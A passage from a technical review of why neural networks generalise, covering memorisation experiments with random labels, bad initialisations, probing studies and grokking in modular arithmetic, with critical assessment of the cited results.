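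A network that gives similar images similar answers will generalise well and will also be slow to fit this loss, so the slowness is some evidence about why networks generalise. But the tendency to give similar answers could come from the architecture and the data, and none of these controls would show whether gradient descent contributes to it. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with several separately tuned optimisers, as it would for the gap in fitting times.

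Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) described the same kind of search as easy in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They added a "poison" term to the loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The term falls as p falls but can't go below zero, so it avoids the instability that led Badger to add a softmax. On a toy problem with points arranged in a spiral, they started from the weights at many stages of an ordinary training run and "easily" found a bad solution close to each one.

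Huang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, with and without wrongly labelled extra images ("poison"). Ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training 28.2%, both with 100% training accuracy, the same initial weights and the same other settings. The poison images came from a separate collection, so the network had not seen the test images, but 28.2% is still too high for a memorising solution in the strict sense. What Huang and colleagues call "easy" or "difficult" can't be compared directly with Badger's use of the terms, because they reported whether the search succeeded and Badger counted epochs. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Badger's epoch counts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) also used wrongly labelled extra images, on new datasets, but to measure how much of weight space the resulting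 solutions fill.

### Stable minima and large basins

Badger explains the results with ideas from dynamical systems. A minimum is a point in weight space from which no small step lowers the loss, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends there. Badger calls a minimum stable if the weights can move some distance away from it in any direction with little effect on the output. The explanation is that stable minima have much larger basins and also generalise.

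The first step uses an example with one weight and two minima. One minimum has a flat floor 2 units wide, the other has a floor 4 units wide, and the slopes on either side add a total of 2 units to each. The basins are then 4 and 6 units wide, a ratio of 2/3. If there are n weights and the widths are the same in every direction, the ratio of the volumes is (2/3)ⁿ. With 1,000 weights, about 1/900 of the number in Badger's own network, the ratio is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶, so a random starting point will practically never be in the smaller basin.

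The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that one basin is wider in all 1,000 directions. If the basins differ in only ten directions, the ratio is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58. The example also has only one basin of each kind. A real network could have vastly more memorising minima than generalising ones, and the small memorising basins might add up to a large share of weight space. Researchers cannot rule this out from geometry alone and have to measure it.

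Badger's direct evidence for the difference in stability is the size of the gradient in the network's first layer. In ordinary training, it peaked at just under 1 and fell to about 0.000005. With the subtracted loss, it peaked at 0.1 and ended at about 0.005, 1,000 times the final value in ordinary training. As Badger acknowledges, a small gradient is not the same as stability. The larger final value may also mean that the two opposing terms were still pulling the weights in different directions.

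The second step is the theorem that "Stable model configurations generalize." The first layer of a network multiplies inputs by weights, so a change in the weights can have the same effect as a change in the input. If a pixel has the value 2 and its weight is 3, raising either one by 10% increases the product from 6 to 6.6. Badger argues that when small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, small changes to the images will hardly affect it either. The report defines generalisation as this insensitivity to small changes in the input.

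This definition is too weak. A classifier that answers "frog" to every picture is perfectly insensitive to changes in the input, and on CIFAR-10 it is right 10% of the time. Training would not end at that classifier, because it does not fit the training data, but the same problem arises for classifiers that do. The earlier memorising solution, with a tiny circle around each red training point, is insensitive to small changes if they never take a point across the edge of a circle, and it still does no better than chance on new points. Insensitivity helps only with test examples that lie very close to training examples, and two photographs of different frogs are usually far apart in pixel values.

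Badger recognises this problem and sketches a second argument for test images that are not close to any training image. It assumes that the network maps images onto a simpler, accurate internal structure. A network whose internal structure is accurate for new photographs has already learned to generalise, so the argument assumes much of what it is meant to explain.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, had worked out the link between weights and inputs with its conditions included. They proved that

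sensitivity to the input ≤ (size of first-layer weights ÷ size of input) × sensitivity to first-layer weights

The fraction matters because a model can be much more sensitive to changes in its input than to changes in its weights. Suppose a model multiplies one input, 2, by one weight, 50. Changing the weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, while changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 5, which is 25 times as much. To get from input sensitivity to a bound on test error, Ma and Ying had to assume that nearly every test example lies within a small distance of some training example, an assumption that the circles violate. They also found that the two sensitivities rise and fall together in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing.

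Later work shows that stability can be a poor guide to generalisation when the input has many dimensions. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved that two-layer networks at minima flat enough for gradient descent to settle in do generalise given enough data, but that the amount required can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Some units in these networks respond to only a few training points, so they can have large weights without making the minimum much sharper. In one simulation, gradient descent with a large learning rate had a mean squared error of about 1.105, and adding an explicit penalty on large weights reduced it to about 0.055.

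Even if both steps of Badger's explanation held, they would not show that gradient descent is responsible. The widths in the basin example are properties of the loss surface, which depends on the architecture, the data and the loss function. The optimiser determines the exact borders between basins, but any method that starts at a random point and moves downhill would usually end in the wider basin. Badger's conclusion that gradient descent is "globally optimal" with respect to the stability of the final weights therefore goes well beyond what the argument supports.

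Wu and colleagues had made nearly the same argument about basins five years earlier and attributed generalisation to the loss surface. They trained three small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits, first with the gradient of the whole training set at every step and then with batches of 128. Test accuracy was between 96.9% and 97.9% with the full gradient, and between 97.9% and 98.5% with batches. The randomness of SGD thus made a small difference among good solutions, much smaller than the difference between a good solution and chance. Both methods follow the gradient, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen without the gradient.

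### Starting from random labels

If basins determine where training ends, it should be possible to choose initial weights that make ordinary training fail. Liu and colleagues did this in 2019. Their final stage of training used the true labels and the usual loss, so it had none of the conflict in Badger's experiment.

They prepared the bad starting weights from the training images alone, without using their true labels. They made several copies of each image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy its own random label. They trained a network on these copies with plain SGD (no momentum, weight decay or data augmentation) until it reached 100% accuracy or stopped improving. They then trained the network from the resulting weights on the original images with the true labels.

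The experiments covered four architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the similar but larger CINIC10, and a reduced version of ImageNet). Nearly all the networks fitted the true labels perfectly from either starting point. With plain SGD, those that started from random labels did worse on test images in every case. The drop was up to 40% on CIFAR-100 and comparatively small for DenseNet40. It grew with the number of copies per image in the first stage, quickly at first and then more slowly.

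Liu and colleagues found that training accuracy rose to 100% just as fast from the start that led to these poor solutions as from the one that led to good ones, not counting the time spent on random labels beforehand. Training that ends in a badly generalising solution therefore need not be slow, and the long runs in Badger's experiment may be due in large part to the loss.

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of the three techniques that plain SGD leaves out. Each figure is the average test accuracy of five runs, and training accuracy was at or very near 100% for every combination.

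| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Data augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues credit explicit regularisation with undoing the damage, and weight decay alone or data augmentation alone did remove most of it. But momentum alone reduced the gap from 28.8 percentage points to 0.2, and momentum is part of the optimiser, not a measure for limiting overfitting. At the setting used here, 0.9, it can make steps up to ten times as large when the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Larger steps may therefore explain the recovery as much as regularisation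 does. Liu and colleagues note that a very large learning rate for a few steps might free plain SGD from a bad start. This would fit Das and colleagues' finding that a well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate removed the effect of large initial weights.

How far the weights moved suggests why plain SGD ends at a poor solution. Liu and colleagues divided the distance between the initial and final weights by the size of the final weights. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, this relative distance was 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from weights fitted to random labels. Those weights were already close to a setting that fits the true labels, and plain SGD stopped there. With all three measures added, the relative distance from the same weights was 12.4. This figure exaggerates how far the network moved, because a ratio that large is possible only if the final weights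 are less than a tenth of the size of the initial ones. Much of it therefore reflects weight decay shrinking the weights.

The same measurements count against one of Badger's suggestions, that noise can be quick to fit because training on it ends in weak minima near the initial weights, while natural data have strong minima further away. On CIFAR-10, the relative distance from a random start was between 0.87 and 0.95 for weights that fit random labels and between 0.81 and 0.95 for weights that fit the true labels, depending on the architecture. By this measure, bad solutions are about as close to a random start as good ones.

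Another result agrees better with Badger's theory. Networks that plain SGD trained from the random-label start were more vulnerable to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the test images, so poor generalisation and sensitivity to the input at least occurred together.

### What a bad start shows about initial weights

The experiment shows that plain SGD does not find generalising solutions from every starting point. Changing the initial weights reduced test accuracy from 84.8% to 56.0%, even though the architecture, training images, labels and optimiser stayed the same. Any bias towards generalising solutions therefore comes from gradient descent combined with a particular kind of initialisation, just as the final weights in the two-weight model depended on the starting weights.

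The random-label weights came from a long training run towards a deliberately useless goal and are presumably very unlikely to be drawn by chance, so they don't show that bad starts are common. Ordinary random starts gave nearly the same accuracy every time, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points for ResNet18. Wu and colleagues drew the initial weights of a ResNet-18 from four quite different random distributions, and average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 79.1% to 84.6%. Also, 56% is not memorisation in the strict sense.

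It is also unclear which property of the random-label weights causes the harm. It could be the traces they contain of the memorised labels, or it could be their size, since fitting random labels may make weights larger and larger initial weights can lower test accuracy by themselves. Training from ordinary random weights scaled up to the same size would show how much of the harm comes from size alone. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) suggests that the cause is what the later layers have learned. In its experiments, training on random labels first could speed up later training on a new task, because the early layers had picked up useful structure from the images. Under some conditions it did harm instead, because the later layers had become too specialised.

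Another group reproduced the basic effect in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021). Their network first memorised random labels, then fitted the true ones with zero training loss, and ended at 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay at such a point, because the gradient of every batch is zero once the loss is zero. The researchers then added fresh random noise to the labels during training, which kept the weights moving, and test accuracy recovered to within 1% of what ordinary SGD achieves from a random start. Label noise, like momentum, changes the training procedure without adding an explicit preference for simple solutions.

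More recent experiments mostly use a milder bad start called a warm start, where the network trains on part of the data, with correct labels, before training on all of it. Networks trained this way often do worse on test images than networks trained on everything from the beginning. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes this to features left over from the first stage. These features may be harder to overwrite than random initial weights, which are designed to be easy to overwrite.

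Explicit regularisation does not reliably repair warm starts. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), networks trained on half the data for 100 epochs and then on all of it for another 100. With weight decay, most of the smaller warm-started networks did better than the same networks trained from scratch without it, but the larger VGG-16 gained no advantage. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that data augmentation brought warm-started networks close to freshly started ones but left a gap. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), a ResNet-18 spent 1,000 epochs on a tenth of the data before seeing the rest. Dropout hardly narrowed the gap there, raising test accuracy by 10.9 percentage points after the warm start and by 10.1 after a fresh one. A gain in test accuracy therefore shows that regularisation has helped a network escape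 its initial weights only if a freshly started network gains less.

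## What networks learn first and what they retain

When Liu and colleagues started plain SGD from weights fitted to random labels, it reached solutions that generalised poorly. This suggests that training tends to keep what a network has already learned. If so, the result of training from ordinary random weights may depend on what the network learns in its first few epochs. Researchers have investigated this by tracking what networks learn during training and by searching the layers of trained networks for traces of general patterns and of individual examples.

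### Easy examples and hard examples

If a network stored every training example separately, no example would be easier than another, and which ones it got right after one epoch would be random. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network for one epoch 100 times, each time with new initial weights and a new order of examples. They did this with natural data, with Gaussian noise in place of the images, and with random labels, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

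If every example had a 10% chance of a correct answer, nearly every example would get between 4 and 16 correct answers in 100 runs by luck alone. The counts for noise images closely followed a distribution of this kind. With natural data, the network got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that the easy examples fit simple patterns, which the network reliably learns within the first epoch.

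Images with random labels varied less in difficulty than naturally labelled ones, but more than chance would explain. One possible reason is that a group of similar images sometimes contains more of one random label than of the others. The images with that label would then be slightly easier to learn.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each example affects training. Let Lₜ be the loss after t updates. The sensitivity of the loss to a training example x is

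gₓ = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

This adds up, over the pixels of x, how much Lₜ would change if the pixel had been slightly different throughout training. The loss-sensitivity of the example is the average of this sum over the updates. The calculation has to trace the effect of x through every update, so the experiment used only 1,000 shrunken handwritten digits and a network with two layers of 16 units.

They measured how unevenly the sensitivity was spread over the examples with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all examples have the same sensitivity, and would be 0.9 if 100 of the 1,000 examples shared all of it equally. Only some examples had a high sensitivity with natural data, while nearly all did with random inputs. This fits the redundancy of natural data, since changing one of many similar examples makes little difference.

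The network still behaved differently on natural and random inputs when every example had its own class. It then had to tell each digit from all the others, so the labels contained no shared pattern, and the difference must have come from the images.

These measurements show that networks treat natural data differently from noise, but they do not show how the learned function changes during training. Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio to track that change. An image is a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most a small amount r can change the network's answer. The ratio is the share of critical samples in a set of images, and a high ratio means many images lie close to a boundary between classes. For CIFAR-10, they set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a change too small to see. The search for such changes can miss some, so the measured ratio is a lower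 bound.

On held-out photographs, the ratio rose during training and then levelled off, whether the network trained on natural data, noise images or random labels. It was higher for noise images and random labels than for natural data. The learned functions thus became more complicated during training in every case, and fitting noise required more complicated functions than fitting natural data.

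The clearest evidence about the order in which networks learn comes from training sets in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. The network first learned patterns that carried over to new images, so its accuracy on held-out images peaked before it had fitted most of its training set. Memorising the random labels then lowered that accuracy, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply.

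Extra capacity may limit this damage. When noise replaced some of the handwritten digits, networks had to be larger to reach the best accuracy on held-out digits. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a larger network can store the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data. The same trend appeared for noise images on CIFAR-10, but not for random labels.

### Linear patterns first

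*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gives "simple pattern" a precise meaning by comparing networks with linear classifiers, which add up the pixel values with fixed weights and compare the total with a threshold. The paper claims that when a network starts from ordinary random weights, a linear classifier can account for almost all of its improvement early in training. It also claims that the network keeps this part of its performance even if training continues until it fits every training example.

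Their measure uses mutual information. For a task with two equally common classes, I(F;Y) is the number of bits that the network's answer F provides about the correct label Y. It is 0 for random guessing, 1 for perfect answers and about 0.53 for 90% accuracy. If L is the answer of the linear classifier, I(F;Y|L) is the information that F still adds once L is known. The performance correlation is the difference:

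μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Dividing μ by I(F;Y) gives the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. If a network gave the linear classifier's answers with random mistakes added, the two would often disagree. The share would still be 100%, because the network's answers would contain no information about the label beyond what the linear classifier's answers contain.

The experiments used plain SGD with small steps and no explicit regularisation. In one, a convolutional network had to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. An artificial classifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed mistakes explained only 31%. μ then levelled off and did not shrink much as the network went on to fit the training set. Results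 on three other tasks followed the same pattern.

The gap between 80% and 31% probably overstates the evidence for linearity. Many linear classifiers do equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network. They did not choose the artificial classifier this way. The other tasks each had a single best linear classifier, so there was none to choose between.

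Networks also appear to pass through more complex stages. Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks of two, four and six layers to imitate the final answers of an 18-layer network, then compared them with it. Each smaller network explained most of the large one's performance up to a certain point and then levelled off. The six-layer network explained 72% at that point, compared with 40% for an artificial classifier of equal accuracy. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks than for the two-layer one.

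A theorem in the same paper shows how a model can keep a pattern while fitting its exceptions. SGD trains a linear model to predict labels of +1 or −1 by minimising the squared error. Each example has a shared feature, which equals the label except in a fraction p of cases, and a private feature that almost no other example has.

If p is 10% and all weights start at zero, the weight on the shared feature ends at about 0.8. For a typical example with label +1, the shared feature contributes 0.8 to the output and the private feature adds the remaining 0.2. For an exception with the same label, the shared feature contributes −0.8 and the private feature adds 1.8. The model therefore fits all its training examples. A new example nearly always has a private feature not seen in training, so only the shared feature affects the answer, and the answer is right 90% of the time.

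Some other weights also fit the training data perfectly, but they ignore the shared feature and store each example by its private one, which gives chance accuracy on new examples. The theorem rules this out only if the initial weights on the private features are small enough, below 0.8 in this example, and it assumes far more features than training examples. Like Liu and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues found that bad initial weights could overcome the bias in real networks too.

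### What networks learn from random labels

Random labels contain no information about what is in a picture, but networks that train on them still learn something about pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* describes networks that trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels and then on 25,000 different photographs. The first stage made the second faster under some settings and slower under others. Final test accuracy on true labels was lower in both cases, so any benefit was to speed. The weights were rescaled to their original size between the stages, so larger weights could not explain the difference.

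Much of the speed gain comes from the early layers. A first-layer filter covers a small patch of the image, perhaps three pixels by three. Patches from photographs differ a lot in some respects, such as overall brightness, and little in others, such as how much they resemble a chequerboard. Statisticians call the directions of greatest variation principal components. The paper proves, for idealised inputs, that training on random labels lines up the variation among first-layer weights with the principal components of the data. Neither the random labels nor the random initial weights favour any direction, so any direction the trained weights favour must come from the images.

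The researchers checked this explanation by skipping the random-label stage. In a small network, first-layer filters drawn at random with the same pattern of variation as the trained ones recovered almost all of the gain. The researchers then calculated filters for three layers directly from the photographs. A network that started with these filters reached 40% test accuracy after 100 updates on true labels, compared with 31% from an ordinary start. After 1,000 updates, the figures were 56% and 53%.

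The same alignment occurs with true labels, because a tiny patch contains almost no information about the class. Some of what a network learns early therefore depends on the images and not on the labels. Training was slower when many of the specialised units in the later layers stopped responding to new images. This affected wider networks less.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* that networks trained on random labels can learn much more useful features if training includes data augmentation. They judged the features with a probe, a simple classifier that works on the output of an inner layer. Their probe gave each test image the most common true label among the 20 training images with the most similar layer outputs. The network had never received these true labels.

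| Training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the probe on test images |
| --- | --- |
| None (random weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

Without augmentation, memorising random labels destroyed most of the useful information that an untrained network preserves. The loss was small in the first layer and grew with depth. With augmentation, the network still memorised every random label, but only in its last layers. The earlier layers learned to group similar pictures. Training was slow, with no visible progress for about 3,000 epochs and then rapid improvement.

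Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the result to the network's limited capacity. Cropping, flipping and recolouring produce more versions of the photographs than the network can memorise one by one. All versions of a photograph have the same random label, so the network can save capacity by learning what they have in common. When each version had its own random label instead, the versions became harder to fit as their number grew, and eventually impossible to fit within about a million updates. Liu and colleagues had also given each altered copy its own label, and the weights their networks learned were a harmful starting point for further training.

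Another control shows that a shared label is not enough for a network to learn useful features. Anagnostidis and colleagues grouped each of 1,000 photographs with 50 different photographs of the same true class, rather than with altered copies of itself, and gave each group one random label. These groups contain more information about the true classes than altered copies do, but the probe reached only 12.4% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 photographs. The useful features thus came from the close resemblance between versions of one picture.

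This is weak evidence that gradient descent is biased towards solutions that generalise. People choose augmentations that keep the subject of a photograph recognisable, so augmentation adds information that the random labels lack. The network's own predictions on new images were also useless, and the probe needed true labels to reach 76.2%.

### Patterns that survive memorisation

A probe can also work without true labels if the training labels are only partly wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of image network on data in which each label had a 20% to 80% chance of being replaced by a random one. At many points during training, they built probes from the same corrupted labels. One probe finds the main directions in which a layer's outputs vary for each class, then assigns a new image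 to the class whose directions best match the layer's output for that image. A simpler probe uses a single direction for each class.

The networks' test accuracy rose early, peaked and then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. In most networks, the first probe's accuracy rose at the same time, but in the best layers it usually fell less and levelled off higher. Ketha and Ramaswamy call this surviving accuracy latent generalisation. When they replaced the final layer's weights with the simpler probe's directions, most networks did better on test images without further training or any correct labels.

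The probes probably succeed because wrong labels partly cancel out. If 40% of the labels are replaced at random, 64% of the images labelled "frog" are still frogs, and each of the other nine classes makes up only 4%. Even with 80% replaced, frogs are the largest group at 28%, compared with 8% for each other class. A direction that summarises the whole group therefore still reflects frogs. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe trained to reproduce the corrupted labels, often did worse. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that fitting those labels harms it.

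Training doesn't account for all of the surviving accuracy. The first probe did better than chance even on networks with random weights. With many wrong labels, the probe was more accurate on some early layers of ResNet-18 before training than the network itself ever became. Some of the accuracy must therefore come from the photographs and the architecture, and only an improvement over the untrained network is evidence of patterns that training discovered and kept. Replacing the final weights generally helped, but ResNet-18 was the main exception.

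### Traces of individual examples

Networks trained on correct labels also retain details of individual examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* used its extra output module to look for such details in a transformer trained on ImageNet. Each image had its correct label and one of 100,000 random labels. The random labels trained only the module, so they could not affect what the rest of the network learned.

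By the end of training, the module predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before epoch 20, when the network's training and test accuracy started to diverge. The module failed when attached to an untrained network, so it could not have memorised the images by itself. It scored almost zero when attached after the first layer and much higher when attached after later ones. The later layers therefore retained enough detail to distinguish individual training images.

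Such detail may not be a record of particular examples. If the module could learn random labels equally well for photographs the network had never seen, its success would be due to features that capture detail in photographs generally.

The researchers also tested whether this detail was harmful by adding a penalty whenever the module succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. It did not help on smaller subsets of ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged. The researchers suggest that storing individual examples is useful when a dataset has only a few examples of some kinds, such as penguins, which differ from other birds. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy, as expected if those labels can only be memorised.

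Results from probes and added modules always depend partly on the probe or module used. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* instead proposes tracking the singular values of each layer's weights, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. A layer with only a few large singular values has a low effective rank. The thesis uses changes in these values to connect memorisation with regularisation and grokking.

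### Twenty networks with the same labels

If gradient descent favours some solutions over others, this should be visible when many networks are trained on the same data from different initial weights. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels, and 20 with random pixels. They compared the networks' predictions on test images.

The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with each other. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on new ones, and the disagreement grew as each network became more confident. Their answers for any test image were spread evenly over the ten classes. With random pixels, the gap in agreement between training and test images was even larger.

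Some of the agreement under true labels follows from accuracy alone. Two networks that each get 80% of the test images right must agree on at least 60% of them. Under random labels, the networks' answers depended on their initial weights. This disagreement is more informative, because networks can score at chance and still agree. For example, their answers would be identical if they all gave a new photograph the label of the training photograph with the most similar pixels. Gu and Tresp had summed up a similar comparison in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

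Early layers develop common features even under random labels, as their alignment with the photographs shows. Attri and Guth therefore go a little too far in suggesting that networks do not seem to use any inductive bias, meaning any built-in preference among solutions, when they memorise arbitrary labels. The 20 networks did, however, lack a common way of extending the random labels to new images.

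Like the comparison of fitting times, this one varies the labels but not the optimiser, so it cannot show that SGD caused the agreement. Networks with weights drawn at random from all those that fit the true labels might agree just as well.

### From order to outcome

Networks trained on images often learn patterns before they memorise exceptions, but this order does not determine which solution they finally reach. When some of the labels are random, a network does well on new images partway through training, then moves to a solution that does worse. If SGD were strongly biased towards the better solution, training would not move away from it to fit the remaining labels. Networks also do not always learn in this order. In certain arithmetic tasks, they learn some wrong labels before the correct ones.

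Networks tend to retain what they learn first, so retention favours generalisation only when those first patterns are useful. A network that starts from random weights retains linear patterns, but one first trained to memorise labels may retain the effects of those labels, which can harm generalisation.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this learning order to SGD with ordinary initial weights, but they compared linear classifiers with artificial ones of equal accuracy and did not compare SGD with other training methods. A method that made small random changes without using gradients and kept the improvements might also find broad patterns first, because one such change can correct the answers to many images at once.

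The order of learning does offer a plausible explanation of how training on natural data avoids pure memorisation. If the patterns a network learns first correctly classify 80% of the training photographs, it only has to fit the other 20%. Storing those as exceptions may do little harm to the rest, just as it did little harm in the model with shared and private features. With random labels, no pattern covers a large share of the examples, so the network has to store nearly all of them.

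## Arithmetic tasks in which memorising comes first

Networks trained on photographs usually learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions, but on some small arithmetic tasks the order is reversed. The network first memorises its training examples, while answering new ones no better than chance, and learns the rule much later or never. These runs use correct labels, an ordinary loss and random initial weights, so they are the strongest apparent evidence against a general bias towards solutions that generalise.

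### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any sum above 112 is reduced by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which becomes 130 − 113 = 17. A network trains on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and is then tested on the rest, where random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

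The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 70 comes just before 71. It has to fill in the missing entries of a large table whose rows, columns and entries are all labelled with these symbols.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other equations barely rose for 100,000 updates and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

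Between roughly update 1,000 and update 100,000, the network was at or very close to a memorising solution in the strict sense. So ordinary training can reach such solutions on correctly labelled data, at least in arithmetic, whereas Badger needed a special loss to force memorisation of photographs.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, cutting that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, cutting it by five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the time limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

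### Small weights and large scores

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give an influential explanation of grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They assume two kinds of circuit, which are mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into scores. One kind stores the training answers, and the other computes the rule.

Researchers understand the rule circuit for modular addition in some detail. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With a modulus of 113, each unit can be a step of 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees. Then 70 becomes 223.0 degrees and 60 becomes 191.2, which add up to 414.2. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 54.2, the angle for 17. A trained network does this with several step sizes at once and gives the highest score to the answer that fits all of them.

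Both circuits can fit the training set, but they may need weights of different sizes to do it. Varma and colleagues trained with the loss

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct score pulls further ahead of the others, so it pushes the weights up even after every training answer is right. Weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. When the rule circuit is the more efficient one, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the stored answers, and its test accuracy then rises.

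Efficiency explains why the network leaves the memorising solution. It memorises first because the generalising circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. Grokking appeared when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When it was less efficient, test loss stayed high. When both tables strengthened equally fast, test loss fell immediately.

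The account can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A rule needs the same weights for 1,000 examples as for 10,000, but memorising needs larger weights with every added example. There should therefore be a critical training-set size above which the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113.

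The researchers first compared how large a network's weights must be to produce a given score by memorising and by using the rule. To measure memorising alone, they trained networks on random labels, and to measure the rule alone, they used networks whose scores came almost entirely from the angle method. Memorising required larger weights as the training set grew, while the weights needed for the rule stayed the same size. Random labels may exaggerate the weights needed to memorise true answers, though, because a network that stores the answer to 70 + 60 can reuse it for 60 + 70, whereas random labels for the two pairs usually differ.

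Varma and colleagues also predicted that grokking could be reversed. To test this, they trained a network on the whole table until it had learned the rule, then continued training it on a small part of the same table. If that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop came at the same size for a range of weight-decay strengths. This fits their account, in which the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Most of the other tasks they tried gave the same result.

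Varma and colleagues also expected that a network might end with a mixture of both circuits close to the critical size. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs ended with middling test accuracy after a delay. This is weaker support for their account, because the absence of a mixture would also have been consistent with it.

The critical size depends on the network's starting weights, even after very long training. One network trained from random weights on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already learned the rule ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 pairs.

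Ungrokking is harder to reconcile with a general bias than grokking is. The network already uses the rule, and the rule still fits every remaining example, yet training moves the network to a solution that fails on new pairs. Weight decay, which people add to improve generalisation, makes the memorising solution preferable here.

### What remains without weight decay

Weight decay is explicit regularisation, so the efficiency account explains little about gradient descent itself. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) identifies it as the main influence on whether and when grokking happens. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) measured delays on modular addition that followed a simple formula, in which halving a weak weight decay doubles the delay.

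However, the million-update run that made grokking famous used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may have an implicit bias that works in the same direction as weight decay. A one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) never grokked without weight decay, but *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reports that grokking usually comes later and less sharply without it.

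Rounding errors may explain some of the failures to generalise. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained a small fully connected network on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, without weight decay, and its test accuracy stayed at chance. Once such a network has every training answer right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which widens the gaps between them but changes none of its answers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct score leads every other score by about 16, the computed probability of the correct class is therefore exactly 1, the loss is exactly zero, and the gradient for the correct class disappears.

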